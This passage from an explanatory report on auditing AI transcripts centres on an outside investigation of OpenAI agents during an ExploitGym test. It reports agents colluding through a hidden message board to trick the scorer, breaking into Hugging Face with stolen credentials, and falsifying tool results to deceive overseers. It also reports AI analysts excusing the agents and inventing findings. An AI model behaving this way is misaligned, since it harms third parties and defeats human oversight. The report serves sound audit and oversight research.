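The fifth step took several rounds. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to state its job explicitly in the prompt.

To validate a scanner, Dubois and colleagues recommend having people read a sample of transcripts that covers every category, successes and failures, and cases where the scanner's result was uncertain. If a scanner only flags what it finds, people must also read some unflagged transcripts to tell how much it misses. Ideally, the readers don't see the scanner's labels or know what result the researchers expect. One careful reader may be enough for an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded. Judgements such as whether an answer is harmful need several readers and a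 measure of how much they agree.

In their example, the refusal scanner chose the same category as the human reader, out of four, on 99.0% of 400 transcripts, and its F1 score for refusal or no refusal was 0.998. But the human labels came from a single researcher, who considered refusals fairly objective. It is also unclear which model produced the result, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. After seeing the results, the researchers refined the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same validation set again, so the second comparison was not an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating on transcripts that nobody used to refine the rubric.

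Agreement was lower when the question needed more judgement, as in the search for faulty τ-Bench tasks.

| Reader | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal scanner | One researcher, 400 transcripts | 99.0% (four categories) |
| Amazon's reviewers | Kirgis and colleagues' manual check, 50 tasks | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same manual check | 80% |
| GPT-5 | The same manual check | 72% |

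On the τ-Bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the manual check about as often as a second team of people did. The two AI judges mostly erred by flagging too many tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. If Kirgis and colleagues had trusted it, they would have thrown out 35 of the 50 tasks.

A high agreement rate can also mean very little if the behaviour is rare. If 1% of transcripts contain a violation, a scanner that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reader 99% of the time. A validation sample with equal numbers of violations and clean transcripts avoids this problem, but it can make the scanner's flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts. In a balanced sample, about 98% of its flags are correct. In 1,000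 ordinary transcripts with 10 violations, it would correctly flag 9 or 10 and wrongly flag about 20, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. Auditors therefore need to know how common the behaviour was in the validation sample.

How much error an evaluator can tolerate depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues use the example of an evaluator looking for agents that delete databases. Such events are rare and people can check each flag by hand, so the evaluator should accept false alarms to miss as few cases as possible. CAISI similarly started with deliberately overzealous reviewers and then had people confirm every successful case it reported. An evaluator who wants to estimate how a behaviour affects success has to control both false alarms and misses, because either can bias the estimate.

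### Readers who ran the test themselves

Most of these evaluators read logs of tests they had run themselves. They had the instructions, the answer key and the scoring code, and if a transcript puzzled them, they could change the setup and rerun the test. An outsider who received UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts would have less information, because the institute doesn't disclose the exact system prompt or which models it used. It withholds the prompt because it sees a small risk that publishing it would affect later tests.

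Even evaluators who run the test themselves may not get a complete record. UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left those models out when it examined how models reasoned about cheating. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought because OpenAI provided it. In return for sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of what METR published.

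Outsiders have made some discoveries by reading published transcripts. The SWE-bench project hosts the logs of entries on its leaderboard. After users noticed that agents could find future versions of the code in a repository's history, other people searched those logs to see how much this had affected the ranking. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation hadn't made clear which was right. These readers could look up the tasks and tests because they were public, but an auditor with transcripts from a developer's private evaluation would have to ask the developer for both.

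## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, read from three successive sets of logs

In the summer of 2026, after agents run by OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and ended up with about sixteen times as many transcripts as they had started with. Outside auditors rarely get to re-examine the same events with better records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three could conclude at each stage and which of their early readings were wrong.

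In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without direct internet access. About 1,200 of them began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Many had tasks that could not be completed by the permitted route, and they used this message board to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. Between July 11 and 13 about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into parts of its production systems. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

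### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, the team started with a partial reconstruction of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, also selected. They also got a full copy of the board's entries, but only late on the last day. In their first draft they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

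On August 3 they sent OpenAI a list of the wider data they would need to be more confident that they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to continue without it, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need substantial extra time to gather everything. The second visit therefore used the same 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI now explained that it had found them by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or the vulnerabilities used.

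For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13, from either model, that contained the location of the message board and the prefix agents put on their messages. This produced 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the older set, the team now had about 1,300 transcripts.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Message board |
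|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later 285 | Signs of steps in the intrusion | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The same | 1.2 million entries |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Any contact with the board, plus the older set | 1.2 million entries |

The set of 285 came from a search for signs of intrusion, which if anything picks out the agents that behaved worst, so it wasn't chosen to make OpenAI look good. But the search can easily miss agents that delegated work or did the earlier research that led to the attack. Judging by the totals, about 100 of the older transcripts also didn't match the new search, so neither rule finds everything.

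An outsider could repeat the new search, though it misses any agent that took part without using the board. OpenAI still ran the search itself, but its rule resembled one that Wijk and colleagues had proposed.

### Tracing messages back to their authors

The team could measure what was missing because the message board was a second record of the same events. They started from messages on the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them.

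Once the investigators had the data from the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search for each message's author. They judged that 15 of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The search found an author among the 285 transcripts for only 3 of those 15.

Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so few messages the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched for the same 15 more thoroughly and found 6, so the team's first search had missed authors whose transcripts it already had. An auditor who counts every failed search as a missing transcript will overestimate how many are missing.

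OpenAI then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of these to the 285 transcripts. Because some searches still miss a match, the true share was probably a little higher, and OpenAI estimated it at roughly 30%. So about 70% of the messages about the attack came from agents whose transcripts the outside team had not seen, or from parts of runs missing from its transcripts.

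The third set gave far better results. The team drew 100 new messages from July 7 to 13, this time on any subject, and told its AI agent to keep trying different methods if the first search failed.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

Most of the six were missing because a transcript ended too early or because a reset of the agent's environment had wiped part of the record. Two of them came from one agent, whose reasoning text mentions seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. (The detailed breakdown adds up to seven such messages, not six, perhaps because one message from a background script appears under two headings.)

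The likely author was in the set for 99 of the 100 messages, from which Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 with one miss is just enough to support "at least 95%" with 95% confidence, so "well over" is a little strong. The exact action was in the set for 93 messages, and they estimate that they had records of a bit more than 90% of what the agents did on the board. The interval for that figure is about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often resets occurred, was that 3% to 4% of the activity had been lost to resets, which is consistent with that figure.

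The method depends on the board being a good record, and there are two reasons to doubt that it is. First, agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages agents exchanged through the package store. That was consistent with the team's understanding, although they didn't check it carefully. Agents also passed files through outside services, though this was apparently a small minority of the traffic. An agent that communicated only through those services could be missing from both the board and the transcripts.

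The second doubt is whether agents altered the board's messages before OpenAI copied them. Agents could write to the board, and some tried to delete or edit messages. The team never saw an attempt succeed, but OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think material changes are unlikely but say they can't rule them out. The board was separate from the transcripts, but it wasn't strictly an independent record, because the audited agents had some control over it.

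### What the larger set changed

The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly in messages and in agents' reasoning, and the team at first took it for a phase in one of the agents' joint projects. During the third visit, they learned that it was a name. The agent that founded the message board had named itself after the program in its ExploitGym task. A second agent with the same task took a similar name and took over its work, and most uses of the word referred to this second agent.

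The first reading was a sensible guess. The founder's first message was:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

To understand it, a reader has to know that PHASEONE comes from the name of a program, ARV010841 identifies the software bug the agent was supposed to use, and "no consumer" means nothing else in the program uses the data the bug affects. Other agents often seemed to understand messages like this immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. In the archivists' terms, the community that could understand the messages didn't include human auditors.

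Reading PHASEONE as a name instead of a phase pointed to a particular agent giving orders rather than a plan with stages. After the second visit, the team had still been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With a nearly complete set of logs, they could trace almost any message to its author, and they found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout. They estimated that PHASEONE's successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents drawn at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to that successor.

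They could also put the joint projects in chronological order. Between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the board went into three approaches to fooling the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. A reader of the 285 transcripts could see a break-in and agents talking to each other, but would have found it much harder to see that many of the agents had spent the previous days on something else, and that they turned to Hugging Face as a possible source of clues.

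Even counting the messages required knowing how the records were made. The board's 1.2 million entries contained only about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. Counting every entry as a message would give a total about 17 times too high. When the team counted from the transcripts instead, they got about 110,000 messages. They think this is also too high, largely because it includes messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

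Some of the published findings still come from the smaller sets. For example, the evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task comes largely from classifiers run on 10 to 30 transcripts. The quotations are clear enough that this finding is probably right, but the sample is too small to show how commonly agents recognized this. Wijk and colleagues try to mark such cases in footnotes, so a careful reader can usually tell which set a claim comes from.

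### Falsified tool results

The third visit also revealed that agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. Those results were no more reliable than the model's own account.

An earlier search for deception had missed this. The search that found the 96 also missed some cases, including one by the board's founder, so the real number is probably higher. All the falsified entries the team found were small tests and easy to recognise.

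The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, but the agents' attempts to deceive the scorer damaged the record for the human readers who came later. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%.

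Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that larger falsifications went unnoticed, since successful tampering might leave no trace. They think this is unlikely because there is a wide gap between the small tests and a falsification that hides itself, and they would expect to have seen attempts in between. They also saw no messages announcing such a success, though they didn't look thoroughly. Their argument is reasonable because the agents discussed so much of their work on a shared board, but it can't replace a separate record of what the agents' computers did, like the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept outside the harness. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, where they might have looked for such a record.

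OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction. That assurance doesn't cover anything the agents themselves did to the records.

### Missing times and missing explanations

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so it was hard to tell which agent had done something first. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power it had, so the team estimated them. They found points where an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions between those points evenly.

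The team tested the interpolation by hiding known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covers stretches where times are easy to predict. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as a check. The team's times were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions it had read directly from the transcripts, and to within a few minutes for the ten it had interpolated.

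That is accurate enough to order events over several days, but not always to determine, for example, which of two agents made a discovery first. In one case, a falsified result appeared to predate the message board. The team now thinks this resulted from a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order or a mistaken classification.

To fill other gaps, the team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and how OpenAI had assembled the data. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted requests from strangers on the board. Another helped the team examine a further 18.8 million entries in the same part of the package store and establish that they were not messages. The team probably could not have learned either fact from the transcripts alone. However, both came from employees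 of the company under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues often attribute such information to OpenAI.

The team describes both the board's entries and the excerpts of reasoning as "difficult to interpret without extensive surrounding context", and they never found some of that context. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Without knowing the cause, a reader might suppose that the attack wound down the following day because the agents had lost interest or finished.

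The report also has gaps because the team wrote much of it away from OpenAI's offices, where they could no longer check the transcripts. They couldn't confirm whether one agent, under pressure from another, had gone through with an experiment that would have ruined its own task. They also lost track of which agent had written a passage they quoted.

### Analysts that saw things the agents' way

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read 1,300 of them. The team had six days, so it gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed agents of their own. The team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

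These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. Their reports were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues describe several errors:

- One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
- A classifier couldn't reliably distinguish messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so the team merged the two categories.
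- A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

The team spot-checked what it could, but the messages were hard to read because they depended on surrounding context, and checking them required that same context. The team expects that errors remain, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the ones it caught.

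GPT-5.6 Sol also had a subtler failing: it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

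A reader that finds excuses for agents will undercount deception, so this kind of error is most likely to affect the reassuring findings. One of these is that agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding from humans. It rests on AI searches and an analyst's summary of them, although OpenAI's own researchers had the same impression. The team warns that stronger cases may exist. The 96 transcripts with falsified results are less affected, because the analyst had to point to specific entries in them.

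Some of the figures received little human checking. AI analysts tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, allowing several motives for each. They tagged 97 as interested in the scorer or its code, and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' runs. When they had to name one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are weak evidence, because the team didn't have time to inspect the classifications carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate. The team's conclusion that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer also draws on its reading of the transcripts.

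The analysts could also have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and reading about agents that colluded might have encouraged it to do the same. The team noticed no lies but isn't confident that it would have. Using an analyst from another developer would have reduced this risk, but not the ordinary errors.

### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. It told the team it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The team saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board, and had to rely on OpenAI's word that nothing critical to the incident had happened between June 26 and July 6.

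The agreement listed seven questions, on topics such as the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning and attempts at concealment. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement omitted three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The team also couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

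The team also couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* states that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and OpenAI told the team that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team therefore couldn't test an explanation in the most direct way, by running the same model again with one thing changed, such as giving it a solvable task.

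OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The team's private report to the company had more than 100, and the rest appear in the published version as marked paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the internal model, how large the agents' budgets were and how often their environments had reset. A statement by the team at the top of the report says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, but it is more useful than no statement, because the team would have had to lie to hide an important cut.

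### Whether it was independent

Critics argued that this was too little for an independent inquiry. The team was small, the questions were narrow, and the period studied was too short to cover the incident's causes and consequences. The company under investigation supplied the data, the computing credits and the AI analyst, and had a say over the text. Whether outsiders would be invited next time also depended on its goodwill. Some compared the arrangement unfavourably with official investigations of transport accidents, where investigators don't need the company's permission. A stronger objection was that the team should have publicly withdrawn once it saw that agents had been coordinating before the period it could study in depth.

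Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from the credits.

The auditors think the work was still worth doing. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the raw reasoning, and answered questions and supplied more data when they asked. They call this an excellent precedent, and the three visits support them in one important respect. After they reported that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, OpenAI repeated the measurement, confirmed the gap and collected a much fuller set. If they had stopped after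 the second visit, as seemed possible at the time, they would have published without finding the falsified tool results and with the wrong reading of PHASEONE.

The critics are right that nothing in the agreement would have prevented OpenAI from refusing at any stage. They are also right that the questions were narrow, since a nearly complete set of transcripts from one week can't show how the behaviour arose in the months before. But the argument for withdrawing is weaker, because the team stated its limits prominently and didn't claim to have found the root cause. Readers can use its findings about that week without accepting any broader conclusion. The outsiders read the transcripts themselves and reached their own conclusions, within terms that OpenAI set.

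### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts its length at 37 pages and the outside team's at 91. The two reports overlap only partly, and neither is a fully independent check on the other. The outside team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI drew partly on the team's work, and the team relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack.

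The two accounts mostly agree where they overlap. Both attribute most of the activity to the internal model and report that the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Both also describe an attempt to replace programs used in the test with modified versions. The outside team never saw this succeed. OpenAI reports that agents got a substitute into the package store, but that it found no evidence that any test loaded it. This agrees with what the team had pieced together from transcripts.

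The outside team counted two working Hugging Face credentials among those an agent found on July 10. OpenAI counts 14 and adds that the agent confirmed the accounts had write access. They may be counting different things.

The longer period that OpenAI covers makes a bigger difference. OpenAI traces the idea of a message board to training runs in May, when one agent left a note asking for a file it couldn't reach and others began to do the same. The internal model was trained while such a board existed. The outside team's chronology could leave a reader thinking that the agents invented the idea on July 8. The outside team mentions the earlier boards but couldn't investigate them, so its nearly complete records of what happened in one week in July were only partial evidence of where the behaviour came from.

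OpenAI also discloses failures of its own that outsiders couldn't examine. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff linked the activity to agents that were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. This admission is fairly credible because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it. But no published work shows an outside reader checking it against the underlying records, and OpenAI may have left out other early warnings.

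The accounts differ most in their emphasis on the agents' motives. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant datasets and solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more to the agents than finding solutions, partly because many of them had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. This difference affects how to prevent a repeat, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are looking for the scorer.

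The outside team lets readers see some of the evidence, whereas OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning by the models, as the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out. Readers who doubt the team's interpretation of the motive can check it against the thirty excerpts OpenAI allowed. However, the team selected those excerpts from transcripts that each run to many millions of tokens.

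## Records of systems in public use

During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could ask OpenAI's researchers what a puzzling record meant. People who study systems in public use can seldom do this. They usually work with whatever the operator publishes or a court orders it to hand over. In four disputes over such records, two about AI systems and two about Facebook, the answer depended on facts that the records left out.

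### Who was behind the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. It opened in late January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Many readers thought the posts were spontaneous. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a collection of the site's posts and comments, still describes it as "populated exclusively by autonomous AI agents".

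The public record of a post contains its text, account, time, community and votes. It doesn't show whether the agent picked the subject or its owner told it what to write. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that keeps an agent's character and memory in editable files. The character file is on the owner's hard drive or virtual machine (Lewis, 2026, *Autoreflection*), so outsiders can't read it.

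Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to fill the gap with timing. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule called a heartbeat, and Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals, while a person who stepped in to prompt it would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

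CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1.0 and the rest were in between. The other 82% of all agents had too few posts to classify. Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

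That is more than the method can support. A heartbeat determines when an agent wakes, not whether it posts. If an unprompted agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts at random half the time, its CoV will tend towards √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, which is in Li's ambiguous range. To get below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts in bursts can exceed 1.0 without human prompting, for example with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 36 hours. Li acknowledges that an agent's personality settings or hosting problems could also make its posting irregular.

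Regular timing is ambiguous because an owner can schedule prompts or give a standing instruction to post about consciousness every four hours. The agents Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent on a four-hour heartbeat wakes only six times a day, so many of them must have been on a faster schedule or posting several times per wake-up. In reply to Li, Lewis argues that regular timing can establish automation but irregular timing doesn't prove that a human intervened. Proof that software sent a post doesn't rule out that the owner chose its content.

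Li had no posts whose origin was known, so the main check on the method relied on an outage. After a security breach, the site went offline and reset every agent's login token. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li took this to mean that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that the share with regular timing rose to 47.9% over the first few days, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before the human operators did. Both figures may be right, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. Since each agent needed a person to reconnect it, the order in which they returned would be weak evidence of who wrote the posts anyway.

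Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li warns that errors may remain because the project took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

Li checked the timing-based classification against promotional language and similar markers in the posts, and against signs such as a lack of followers in the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners. Neither group of signals had a significant association with timing. Li takes this as evidence that each signal captures a different kind of human involvement, but it could equally mean that one or more of the signals doesn't capture human involvement at all.

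Li's finding that no viral story started with a clearly autonomous agent is limited by its small sample. Li traced six stories to their first posts but could classify the timing of only four of the accounts. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous by this measure, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

The timing of comments gave much firmer evidence about spam. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in the early part of Li's data, nearly all of them on February 5. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Four unrelated agents would be very unlikely to do this across 877 posts, so the accounts were almost certainly running on coordinated scripts. It is less clear whether one person controlled all four, because their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts.

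*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a better classifier could not determine whether an agent wrote a single post on its own or on its owner's instruction. For any post an agent wrote on its own, the owner could have given a private instruction that led to the same text at the same time. The public record is consistent with both explanations, as the agent's log was in the email example. The paper allows that an agent probably acted alone if it responded to an unexpected event faster than a person could write an instruction, but a slow response does not settle the question. Groups of agents can also differ measurably even when nobody can classify their individual posts.

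People could post directly on Moltbook, although Zerhoudi and colleagues assume that an AI agent wrote every post. The security company Wiz discovered this when it found the site's database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a person could pose as an agent with a simple web request, and the site had no way to check whether a poster was an agent. The database listed only 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents.

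The widely noticed ratio of 88 agents per owner mainly reflects registrations. Li found only 55,932 agents that had posted anything, and 18,651 owner accounts in the public metadata. If those two counts cover the same agents, the average owner had about three active agents.

Some of the misleading evidence was deliberate. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Checking the site could expose the third, but explaining the other two required outside information about the accounts.

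It remains unclear whether most posts came from agents acting autonomously or under human direction. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that its two months of data cannot distinguish autonomous agents from human-directed or human-operated ones. Posts in the *Form Without Function* (2026) collection have a verification status, such as "verified" or "bypassed", but passing a check wouldn't reveal what the owner had told the agent to write. A researcher would need the owner's prompts and settings to determine that.

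### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Outsiders may lack the context to interpret conversations even when they know the conversations came from real users. The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users. OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of conversation logs (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026). The Times originally sought 120 million of them. OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would need about 12 weeks to anonymize them (The Decoder, 2025).

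The sample was therefore defined by size, not subject. OpenAI then objected to handing over all of it. In a November 24 filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about infringing outputs. It proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs.

The 99.99% figure implies that fewer than 2,000 of the sampled conversations are relevant. If OpenAI holds 20 billion logs and drew the sample at random, 2,000 relevant conversations in the sample would correspond to about 2 million in the full set. Estimating a rate also requires the irrelevant conversations.

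Under its proposed search, OpenAI would have selected the logs itself, though it had an interest in the result. Even a search done honestly can miss copied passages that mention neither the newspaper nor the article's title.

OpenAI also objected on privacy grounds. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), it said it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale". In its December 10 filing, OpenAI cited a law review article on the failure of anonymization and noted that the court had also ordered production to a second group, the class plaintiffs (OpenAI, 2025).

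Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the search proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein relied on three protections for users: the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and an existing protective order. His ruling requires OpenAI to produce the sample but doesn't decide whether ChatGPT infringed anyone's copyright.

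OpenAI said the de-identification was "intended to remove or mask PII and other private information", Ars Technica reported. PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses. Removing it protects users but can also remove context that a reader needs, depending on how much is masked.

Suppose a user wrote, "I'm [NAME] from [ORGANIZATION]. Print the full text of my article." Without the masked details, an auditor can't tell whether the user was the article's author, someone trying to avoid a paywall or a lawyer testing the system. If the masking also removes account identifiers, 500 attempts to get around a paywall look the same whether they came from one user or 500. Replacing each identifier with a consistent code would let auditors tell these cases apart, but it would also make users easier to re-identify, because someone could combine clues from all of a user's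 conversations.

Masking can even affect evidence of copying. News articles contain many names, and if the process masks names in ChatGPT's answers as well as in users' questions, a passage copied word for word may no longer match the original. A search for copied passages would then have to allow for the masked words. The plaintiffs could see some of what was lost by asking for labels that state what kind of detail each mask replaced, and for a description of the masking rules.

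De-identification deliberately removes information, but the removal is disclosed. The sample could show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles in ordinary use if it was drawn at random and the masking left the copied text recognizable. It may never show who asked for the articles or why. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs can't copy or print data that isn't directly relevant to the case, which limits how far anyone else could recheck a rate they calculated.

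### Half of Facebook's American users

Researchers used Facebook's data for about two years without knowing that some of it was missing. Facebook had supplied it through Social Science One, a programme that gives approved academics access to company data. The dataset recorded how people viewed, clicked on and shared links, broken down by age, country and political leaning. It contained 42 trillion numbers, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

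In September 2021 Facebook told the researchers that the US data left out everyone whose political leaning it couldn't detect, about half of its US users. The missing users were probably less politically polarized than the others, so their absence could distort findings on the questions many of the researchers were studying.

As with the 700 missing transcripts, the size of the dataset did not help. If 10% of the recorded users had clicked on a false story, the share among all users could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. A researcher could narrow that range to between 5% and 10% by assuming that less political users click on such stories no more often than others, but would first need to know who was missing.

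Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with a report on Facebook's most widely viewed content, which the company had published in August 2021. The two didn't match, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). The report wasn't independent of Facebook, but it was useful because it didn't share the dataset's error. The dataset alone gave no obvious sign that half the users were missing.

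This dataset was known to include only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, and Allen (2021) had examined how much that threshold could bias results. Facebook announced the larger error a few weeks after that work appeared. *Addendum to: Research note* describes how the researchers then went back to find out how the error had affected their own analysis. They had been able to study the threshold from outside because it was documented, but had no reason to look for the error until Facebook announced it.

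Facebook called the omission of its less political users a technical error and apologized. Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chairman of Social Science One, called it "a fundamental breach of promises". The available evidence fits an error better than deliberate selection. A company that wanted to look less polarizing would have had little reason to leave these users out. Business Insider reported that in the same period a Facebook spokesperson was citing studies of this dataset to rebut criticism about misinformation, which would have been risky if the company had known about the flaw. Researchers who received the data would have been misled whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

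### A news feed that changed during an experiment

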